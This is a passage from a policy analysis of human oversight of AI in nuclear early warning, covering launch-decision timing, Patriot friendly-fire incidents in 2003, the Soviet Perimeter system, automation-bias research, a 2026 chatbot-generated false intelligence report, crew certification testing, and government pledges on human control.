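*Time* is the easiest to estimate. The deadline for a launch order, counted from the attacker's launch, is the attacking missile's flight time minus the time the defender's own missiles need to get away. A veto based on radar evidence has to fit between the radar detection and that deadline. The American figures below are the rough ones used earlier. The Soviet ones come from General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, whom Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed for the Pentagon (*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995).

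| Minutes after the attacker's launch | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Radar confirms the attack | 15 | 16 |
| Last moment for a launch order | 23 | 28.8 |
| Time between the two | 8 | 12.8 |
| Left if the leader takes ten minutes after radar confirmation | None (2 minutes short) | 2.8 |

Korobushin said an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site and the missiles were ready within 60 seconds. He considered this more than enough time. But his figures end when the missiles leave their silos, while the American figure of seven minutes includes the climb to high altitude. Adding even three minutes for the climb would use up the Soviet margin.

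In the American column, deliberation must begin by minute 13 if the president is to have ten minutes, and the radars can't confirm anything by then. A warning officer whose only power is to stop an alarm from reaching the president would therefore have to use it without independent evidence. It would be better for warning software to let the officer withdraw the alarm at any time until the order goes out, much as an Air Force operator can withdraw consent until launch. The officer would then have the eight minutes after radar detection to do so.

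Even that may be too short, since Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert during the false alarm of June 6, 1980. If a submarine-launched missile has a ten-minute flight, an order must be given by minute three, which leaves no time for a useful veto.

*Separate evidence* has to reach the person by a route that the AI does not control. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes how duty officers at American centers outside NORAD could compare NORAD's analysis, which drew on every sensor, with a separate display of readings sent directly from a few of the sensors. Replacing both with a fused AI display would be more convenient, but it would remove the officers' best reason to reject a warning.

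An officer with *authority to refuse* needs more than a button to reject a warning. The officer must be able to report that the warning is false without first proving it to the software's owners, and commanders must expect this to happen now and then. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that this check could also be lost if a country trusted its warning algorithms completely and cut the number of watch officers or left them out altogether.

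A launch system has a tolerable default, which is to do nothing. For a warning system, neither silence nor an alarm is a safe default. One solution is to share information automatically but require a person to decide on any irreversible action. An alarm would appear on every screen without anyone's permission, but launching in response would require a separate decision.

Some reversible steps, such as starting bomber engines, might reasonably go ahead unless an officer stops them. But these steps can still do harm. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited in 2001, points out that an opponent may interpret a higher alert as willingness to attack.

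How well a state can tolerate inaction also depends on how confident it is that its forces would survive a first strike. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is, the less likely it is to automate in dangerous ways. A government that expects to lose its whole arsenal may see an officer's hesitation as the main danger and try to design a system that removes it.

### Patriot in 2003

Several of these conditions were missing when Patriot, an American air and missile defense system, operated in combat. In semi-automatic mode, an operator starts each engagement and is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington research center, John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, described Patriot as one of the Pentagon's first tactical systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

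During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, which summarized the official inquiry. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter. Its pilot bombed the radar because the false reading made him believe he was under attack.

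Two of the eleven targets destroyed, or 18 percent, were therefore friendly. This is another example of the base-rate problem. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties and Iraq fired few missiles, so even a very small rate of misidentification made friendly aircraft a large share of the targets destroyed.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, carried out the inquiry. According to MIT Technology Review, it found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly. The batteries also had little or no contact with other military systems, including the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and could in theory have told them to hold their fire. Operators therefore had almost nothing to check the software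 against. According to SpaceNews, the task force concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

Commanders sent Patriot to war even though the Army already knew about these problems. A briefing obtained by Government Executive acknowledged that earlier exercises and tests had shown that Patriot positively identified too few aircraft (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). The task force wrote that it "remains puzzled" why the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

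The Army's briefing recommended manual operation and told units to make every effort "to avoid autonomous fire units". In air defense, an autonomous unit usually means one that has lost contact with its headquarters, so the second instruction may be as much about communications as software. Manual operation and contact with headquarters would both help, since manual control is of little use if the operator cannot find out what the target is.

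The task force accepted that a heavy missile attack would require the automatic design, because operators could not handle so many targets in time. But commanders had set up the batteries for that attack and then used them in skies full of friendly aircraft. A nuclear warning system automated for a surprise attack would likewise operate in peacetime nearly all the time, when almost every alarm is false.

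### Perimeter

Perimeter, the Soviet system that Western writers often call the "Dead Hand" or a doomsday machine, was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. The hardware is fairly well established. Command rockets would broadcast launch orders and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, and silo missiles could then launch without any action by their local crews, who were out of the loop by design. Accounts differ on who would fire the command rockets, or whether they would fire automatically.

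Under the original Soviet plan, a leader who received the first signs of an attack could activate the system in advance. The command rockets would then launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The leadership would have been on the loop, in the kind of arrangement that the US Air Force advises its own designers to avoid. In an American weapon, a failure that breaks the link to the operator should cancel the signals, whereas the activated Soviet system would have launched its rockets if it heard nothing from Moscow.

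A serious argument for the plan was that a leader facing an ambiguous warning could activate Perimeter instead of launching at once, and cancel if the warning proved false. But officials rejected this version because they worried that they might be unable to stop the automatic sequence.

Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s that describe a related idea, in which the government would switch on the automatic mode in a "threatening period" and notify the adversary, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. The documents also show that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated in this mode. That left a reserve command post that could issue the launch order only if it had prior authorization, had confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. Someone there would still have had to assess the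 situation, although Podvig says outsiders don't know how much freedom the operators had.

Former insiders disagree about whether an automatic trigger was ever built. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his staff had designed one with seismic, light and radiation sensors. He said that two senior officials approved it, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice and nobody built it. Yet Korobushin had said in December 1992 that such a system was in place and could launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button. When asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he replied that it was not switched on and was meant only for a crisis.

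In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable, while several others said that the automatic trigger was deployed. These are recollections, and interviewers wrote up Surikov's and Korobushin's accounts from notes. The documents that Podvig cites make the version with a human in the reserve command post more likely, but they do not establish what an officer could have switched on in a crisis.

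Perimeter's current state is even less certain. The news agency Interfax headlined an interview with Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Russian missile forces, with the claim that Russia had modernized the system (russiandefpolicy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates the report). No public document shows what changed.

### Automation as a threat

The loss of human control, treated so far as a drawback, may be an advantage for a government that wants to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, start from the familiar problem that a threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The prospect of retaliation does not affect a computer's decision unless someone programs it to. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up the ability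 to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version humans kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. The table shows how the automated threat changed the answers.

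| Respondents | Believed chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacked | Support for attacking anyway | Believed risk of a nuclear accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but possibly by chance | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament (MPs), October 2024 | About the same, 39 percent | 9 points lower | About the same |

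The second experiment used milder wording that no longer said a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, and the effect on support was weaker. Even in the first experiment, between 42 and 47 percent of people favored crossing Putin's red line under either kind of threat.

The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. They did not think the automated threat was more likely to lead to nuclear use, but they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate, or thought an automated system would give them a better excuse for backing down. They also concede that, given the MPs' answers on credibility, governments have somewhat limited incentives to automate. Their later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), opens less carefully, describing automated threats as more credible without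 distinguishing the MPs from the public.

One weakness of the experiment is that respondents had no reason to doubt the machine was real, because the scenario said British and American intelligence had confirmed that Russia had turned it on. In practice, Putin could announce an automatic system and secretly keep an override. Lin points out that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs, and Russia is unlikely to show NATO its launch code. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the announcement would raise the opponent's fear even if it had only some chance of being true. That is plausible, but the effect would presumably be smaller than in the experiment, which removed the doubt.

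The bigger objection is that the machine would act on false alarms as readily as on real ones. With the earlier figure of one false alarm a decade, a system left on for thirty days would have about a 0.8 percent chance of launching by mistake. But the Estonian trigger is an attack by ordinary missiles or aircraft in the middle of a war, which is much easier to confuse with something else. At one false alarm a year, the chance over the same thirty days would be about 8 percent. Some of the threat's power comes from this risk, since the opponent may back down for fear of an accident. But the government making the threat runs the same risk and has given up the means of correcting the mistake.

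Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want an American "dead hand" to deter a first strike that leaves too little time for a response. The Pentagon does not appear to be moving in that direction. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that bringing AI into the Pentagon's nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to using it for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

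## How well people catch a machine's errors

An officer with the time, evidence and authority to reject a false warning may still not notice that it is false. Anyone assessing a warning system should therefore treat the officer as another component with an error rate. Psychologists have measured such rates since the 1990s, mostly with students, pilots and doctors. People catch far fewer machine errors than the phrase "human in the loop" implies, and they tend to be worst at noticing what the machine has left out.

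### The joint error rate

A machine's mistake does harm only if the person also misses it:

chance of an uncaught error = chance of a machine error × chance that the person misses it, given that error.

If software mislabels 1 event in 1,000, a supervisor who catches 90 percent of its mistakes leaves 1 uncaught error in 10,000 events, while one who catches 50 percent leaves 1 in 2,000.

The words "given that error" matter because some mistakes are much easier to spot than others. Suppose 80 percent of the software's errors are obvious and the officer catches all of them, while the other 20 percent are subtle and the officer catches half, for an overall catch rate of 90 percent. The developers then release a version that no longer makes the obvious errors. Its error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, but the officer catches only half of the remaining errors, so 1 event in 10,000 still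 goes wrong, as before. A program office that assumed the officer would still catch 90 percent would have expected 1 in 50,000.

Supervisors also overrule the machine when it is right. The table shows what happens to 100,000 events.

| Arrangement | Machine errors that get through | Correct outputs wrongly overruled | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Person catches 90% and never overrules a correct output | 10 | 0 | 10 |
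| Person catches 50% and overrules 1 correct output in 10,000 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Person catches 90% and overrules 1 correct output in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

In the last row, a fairly vigilant person makes the system slightly worse than the software alone, because the software is right so often that even rare interference with its correct answers outweighs the benefit of catching its errors.

The totals count all mistakes equally, but in missile warning some mistakes are worse than others. A single score also hides too much, since an officer in the earlier one-sensor example who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about 99 percent of the time. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, recommend assessing the person and the computer as one system, with its own rates of false positives and false negatives.

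### Cockpit experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It produces two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite better evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

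Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. The aided students also followed 65 percent of the aid's wrong instructions, and only one of them rejected all six.

The 41 percent figure matters for using the launch classifier as a second reader, because the assurance case for that role assumes that crews look just as carefully when the classifier reports no launch. If the aided students noticed every event the aid announced, they would miss events only among the 6 percent it left out. Had they stayed as alert as the unaided students, they would have missed 3 percent of those, or about 0.2 percent of all events. At the measured rate of 41 percent, they would miss 2.4 percent of all events, which is not much better than the 3 percent missed with no aid.

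The aid still raised the average score, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. Aided students got about 11 more events right among the 88 that the aid handled correctly, and about 6 fewer right among the 12 that it got wrong. The aid was therefore worth having only if a mistake on one of those 12 events did less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was about 81 percent reliable at announcing events when the true figure was 94 percent.

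Pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. They later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

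Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to recall expected cues that had not been there. Investigators who interview a warning crew after a false alarm should therefore not rely on the crew's memory of which displays it consulted.

A second person is the traditional safeguard. If two people each caught 90 percent of errors independently, only 1 percent would get past both. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. Two officers who watch the same screen may be little better than one because they may miss the same errors, as two networks trained on the same archive can.

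These experiments are old, and the students had little at stake. The aid was also wrong far more often than a launch classifier would be. This probably helped the students catch its errors, since people have less reason to check a machine that almost never fails.

### Newer studies of people and AI

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military task on a much larger sample in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then saw advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew more. A short course might therefore leave officers with just enough knowledge to trust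 AI too much, which is a reason to train them thoroughly or not rely on the training at all. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a mistake.

Experts also miss machine errors. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all experience groups rated about 80 percent correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave doctors in Pakistan about 20 hours of training in AI, then access to a language model's advice. Doctors who saw advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73 percent, while those who saw advice without errors scored 85 percent.

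The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. This loss was about a quarter of a standard deviation and was concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding people tended to reduce performance when the AI was better.

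A plausible explanation is that people who are better at a task than the machine can also tell when it is wrong. That would suggest giving a warning officer the tasks people do better, such as comparing a report with radar data or the political situation. Asking the officer to reclassify a hot spot from the same infrared data would add little if the classifier is better at it.

In a January study from the Wharton business school, reported by Defense One (2026), people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on an answer even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

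There is much less public evidence about military officers. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed colleagues at American war colleges about how much they trust AI-enabled weapons. But the students who underrated their aid still followed it, so asking about trust is a poor substitute for measuring how often people catch errors.

### Rare events, time pressure and lost skill

People are bad at finding things they rarely see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, roughly as airport screeners search luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

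A warning officer would encounter machine errors even less often. If the software makes one error in 1,000 outputs and produces ten outputs a day, it errs once in 100 days. An officer who works one shift in five would encounter an error about once in 500 days. Most officers would never in their careers encounter an error that involved a real attack.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people to watch for failures, which people do badly. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators also lose skills they do not practice, and they need those skills most when the automation fails. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because their work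 gives them the least practice.

A study of Polish colonoscopy centers, published in 2025 by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, suggests that people can lose skill within months of starting to use AI. Before the centers introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of ordinary examinations. After AI came into routine use, they found them in 22.4 percent of examinations done without it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. If officers lost skill at a similar rate, the claim that the existing warning system still works when the classifier fails would weaken every year, even if the equipment stayed the same.

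Time pressure adds to the problem even when people are diligent. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a more sensitive tool usually produces more false prompts, each of which takes time to examine. People may then run out of time to search the raw data and miss a target that the tool did not flag. In their study of computer-aided mammography, the tool helped some readers on some cases and caused some readers to make more errors on others. Some of the readers who made more errors distrusted the tool. Lowering the classifier's threshold to catch dimmer launches could therefore cause the crew to miss launches that they would have found unaided.

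Shanahan expects automation bias to be strongest in a crisis, when information is ambiguous and people are under extreme stress. The experiments described here did not reproduce that stress. Stress might make some officers more careful, but they would have only minutes to check the machine's output.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a mistaken intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

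The error began when a special operations command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its official list of cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which apparently made the analysis look like any other.

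Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN story describing how the military prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and military planes already in the air. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation and found that the chatbot had been wrong.

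CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions. Three Democratic senators later asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the material the senators released did not independently confirm the failure. The public account therefore depends on four anonymous sources.

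At least two human checks failed. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, and the people who received the report initially acted on it without examining the evidence behind it. They were in the loop, since no ship would have been boarded without their orders, but the finished report they were judging did not show where its central claim came from. Shanahan's proposal to require disclosure of generative AI, described earlier, might have led them to examine the evidence sooner.

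Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that CNN does not explain how the officials eventually discovered the error. If the military requires a review of the evidence before every boarding, it had a working safeguard that operated very late, but if somebody merely became suspicious, the outcome depended on luck.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their data, and that with AI "it’s so much easier to be confident in the assessment". On this view, AI made an old failure more likely, which fits the evidence better than blaming the chatbot alone.

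A chatbot that interprets a manifest is very different from a frozen classifier, so the case cannot be used to estimate how often a classifier would err. It is more relevant to decision support, where an AI-written summary could reach the president's advisers in the same way. Officials also had time for a late check because the ship was slow, and a missile warning crew would not have that time.

The Pentagon is not well prepared to prevent a repetition. Schuler relays CNN's finding that military and intelligence organizations have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026.

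### Remedies

*Explanations* are the most popular remedy but one of the weakest. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. A classifier that highlighted the pixels behind its "launch" label might likewise persuade an officer to accept a false alarm, because a bright reflection would also look convincing.

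*Showing uncertainty* has a better rationale, since it could direct attention to doubtful cases. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI system but did not make the joint human-AI decisions more accurate. People also need independent knowledge to judge the cases that the score marks as doubtful. In missile warning, the score must also account for how rare real attacks are, or it will mislead the officer.

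*Recording one's own judgment first* makes people think before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar methods on 199 people. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. They would also use up some of the few minutes a warning crew has.

People can get around a rule to judge before seeing the machine's output without breaking it. Alberdi and colleagues studied mammography readers who were supposed to examine each image before seeing the computer's prompts, and not to cancel a planned recall because the computer had flagged nothing. But a reader who expects prompts may put off deciding about a borderline case until they appear, so the tool affects the first judgment before it has displayed anything. Officers might do the same with a faint hot spot, which would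 make their written first judgment less independent than it looked.

Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors (following a machine's wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing a problem the machine didn't flag). An officer trained to doubt alarms can check a specific alarm, but has no cue to start checking when the classifier stays silent.

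Planted errors may be better suited to omissions because they give people practice at finding things. Airport scanners project fictitious weapons onto X-ray images of real bags and notify the screener afterwards. A warning office should instead plant launches on a simulator with no connection to the real network, to avoid a repeat of NORAD's 1979 false alarm.

Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of what they were told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Commanders can look for such people when they select crews, but ordering crews to be careful is unlikely to make them feel accountable.

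### Testing a crew before certification

A certifying authority could test the crew supervising the software as well as the software itself. The test would cover a specific combination of crew, software version, displays and procedures, because changing any of these can change the share of errors the crew catches. An independent organization would write the scenarios and keep them secret.

The crews would work full shifts on a simulator, including quiet nights, with their normal telephone calls and other duties. Most of the software's outputs would be correct, but a few would contain planted errors, including false alarms, such as a reflection labeled "launch", and missed launches. In some scenarios radar data would expose the error right away, and in others the crew would have to wait for the data. The simulator should log which displays the officers open and when, since their recollections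 may be wrong.

By the zero-failure rule, crews would have to catch about 30 planted errors without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that they catch at least 90 percent of errors. They would have to catch about 300 to show that they catch at least 99 percent. They would have to review about 3,000 correct outputs without overruling any to show that they overrule fewer than 1 in 1,000.

Making the errors rare enough is difficult. At one error in 1,000 outputs and ten outputs a day, a single crew would need more than eight years to be shown 30 errors. Testers could raise the error rate to 1 in 100 and divide the work among 30 crews, each working ten days and facing one error on average. But Wolfe's volunteers missed fewer targets when targets were common, so this test would probably overstate how well crews catch rarer errors. Running part of the test at 1 in 20 would show how quickly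 the catch rate changes with frequency and give some basis for estimating it at 1 in 1,000.

Pooling crews also makes it hard to spot a crew that never checks anything, because it would appear as a single miss among the 30. Testers who saw a miss would need to give that crew more scenarios before attributing the miss to bad luck.

Testers should also run the same scenarios with the crew alone and with the software alone, to see whether the combination outperforms the better of the two. In Vaccaro's data, it usually does not. Crews would need a new test after each major software update, because the remaining errors may be harder to notice. They would also need a yearly test without the software to detect lost skill.

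This program would cost far less than collecting thousands of recorded launches, and it would address the weakest claims in the case for a second reader. But it could not show how officers behave when they believe missiles are really coming.

### When the machine deserves deference

Some of this evidence can be used to argue against human supervision. If people miss half of a machine's errors and sometimes overrule it when it is right, a good enough machine might do better alone. In a 2024 experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent, only slightly more than the 74 percent scored by those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

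People also cause disasters that are at first blamed on AI. After a US missile hit a school in Iran in February 2026, critics suspected an AI targeting system. Former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign said that people were responsible, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Investigators found that someone had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Software that alerted a planner to the note might have saved the children.

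Shanahan accepts that people are "highly fallible" and that AI will match or exceed them at more national security tasks, but does not conclude that AI is always the right answer. For missile warning, the case for deferring to the machine depends on which of its decisions the person would overrule.

The earlier sensor gives 0.1 false alarms and 0.00099 true alarms a year. If a crew with separate evidence rejects 90 percent of the false alarms and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the true ones, each year it stops 0.09 false alarms and dismisses about 0.0001 true alarms. Keeping the crew is worthwhile unless dismissing a real attack is more than about 900 times as bad as passing on a false alarm. A government whose submarines would survive the attack could hardly consider it that much worse.

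Now suppose the crew can also declare an attack when the software has labeled an event harmless. The software misses 1 percent of attacks, which is one missed attack every 100,000 years at the assumed rate. Even if the crew caught all of these, it would add a false alarm every year if it mistook 1 in 1,000 harmless events for an attack. The crew should be able to ask for another look at an event the software has labeled harmless, but it would need radar or other separate evidence to raise an alarm.

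A record of disagreements between crews and the software, in shadow trials or on the simulator, would settle the matter. For each one, analysts would note which was right and what information the crew had that the software lacked. If crews with only the infrared data were usually wrong, a warning office should let the software sort fires from reflections and give its officers other work. It should protect their power to reject an alarm, however accurate the classifier became, if crews with radar data were usually right. A few years of ordinary operation could supply thousands of harmless events for this comparison, but every attack would have to be simulated.

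## What governments have promised about human control

How much authority a warning office's crews should have depends partly on what governments have promised. Since 2022 the United States, Britain, France and China have all pledged in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The pledges cover different steps, most are not binding, and outsiders have almost no way to check them. None includes a pass-or-fail standard for a launch classifier.

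| Commitment | Steps it covers | Does it bind? | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-British-French working paper, July 2022 | "Informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | No, a political pledge | No |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for starting and ending nuclear use | US policy, which a president can change | Congress can question officials |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Design, testing and use of autonomous weapons | Yes, inside the Pentagon | The text is public, but most test results are not |
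| US-led political declaration, November 2023 | Military AI in general, with no nuclear clause | No | No |
| Military AI summit "Blueprint for Action", September 2024 | Nuclear decision-making | No | No |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use" nuclear weapons | No | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defense act for 2025 | Mainly carrying out a president's decision | A statement of principle in a law | Congress can question officials |
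| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | All of NC3 | No | Only where governments publish their policies |

### Which steps the words cover

In the Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all "actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." about starting or ending nuclear use. When President Joe Biden met Chinese President Xi Jinping in November 2024, they affirmed a narrower principle of "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That principle clearly covers the order itself, but it may not cover the warning and advice that come before the order or the transmission that comes after.

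Read broadly, the American promise covers the launch classifier, because the warning crew's report informs the president's decision and software that rejects a hot spot can determine whether there is a report at all. But today's rule-based software already rejects hot spots without human approval. Either the United States has been breaking its promise from the start, or "actions critical to informing" means something narrower, such as the crew's assessment of an alarm. Under the narrower reading, officials could replace the old filter with a neural network without breaking the promise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin notes that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning information.

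The sentence's history supports the narrower reading. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, describes it in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview. In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and McGuire suggested that the government adopt the idea. Pentagon staff found it odd and asked why anyone would use AI that way. McGuire says the sentence got into the review almost because the staff "had bigger fish to fry". McGuire considers it "profoundly wrong" to summarize the policy as "no AI in NC3", and wants AI throughout the system as long as the president makes the decision.

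This history is a reason not to rely too heavily on single words, but the Pentagon did publish the word "informing", and it matters more as the military uses more AI. In March 2026 the head of STRATCOM called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyze and interpret "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball quotes the statement in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Interpreting data is a large part of informing a president. STRATCOM could make the promise much clearer by listing which of these interpretations a person must approve before they go further.

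The American review's wording differs from Biden and Xi's in two other ways. It also covers decisions to end nuclear use, and its promise applies "in all cases". McGuire expects AI to make many decisions once a nuclear war has begun, perhaps including some about further strikes, but the promise makes no exception for that situation.

"Human control" is also a looser term than "human in the loop". Under the original Soviet plan for Perimeter, a leader could have switched on an automatic launch and cancelled it later. Such a system would have no human in the loop, because the launch would go ahead unless someone stopped it, but a government could still claim that a human had controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons.

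Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under Biden, describes a harder case in the same interview, in which a president approves one attack option and autonomous weapons already in the region carry it out without further approval. He says no US nuclear delivery system works this way today. Such an attack would satisfy the Biden-Xi sentence but would be hard to reconcile with keeping a human in the loop for every critical action in "executing" the order.

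The three-country working paper uses the "informing and executing" wording but, as Shanahan points out, does not mention AI. It therefore applies equally to the rule-based software that has been in the warning chain for decades.

### The clause that dropped out

In 2023 the United States asked other countries to endorse a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The original draft included the working paper's nuclear clause, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

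According to Su and colleagues at the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the United States dropped the clause because it wanted the support of countries without nuclear weapons. Officials from those countries had objected in closed meetings that a pledge to keep humans in control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Without this explanation, the omission looks like an American retreat.

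Although the declaration has no nuclear clause, it calls for rigorous testing of military AI throughout its service life. This covers a launch classifier, so on testing the declaration is more relevant to the classifier than the nuclear pledges are. But Lin observes that each government may decide for itself what words such as "responsible" and "appropriate" mean.

### American rules with more force

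In section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is authentic and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. These safeguards protect the order and its execution, but the section does not address how software informs the president. It also sets no test, deadline or penalty.

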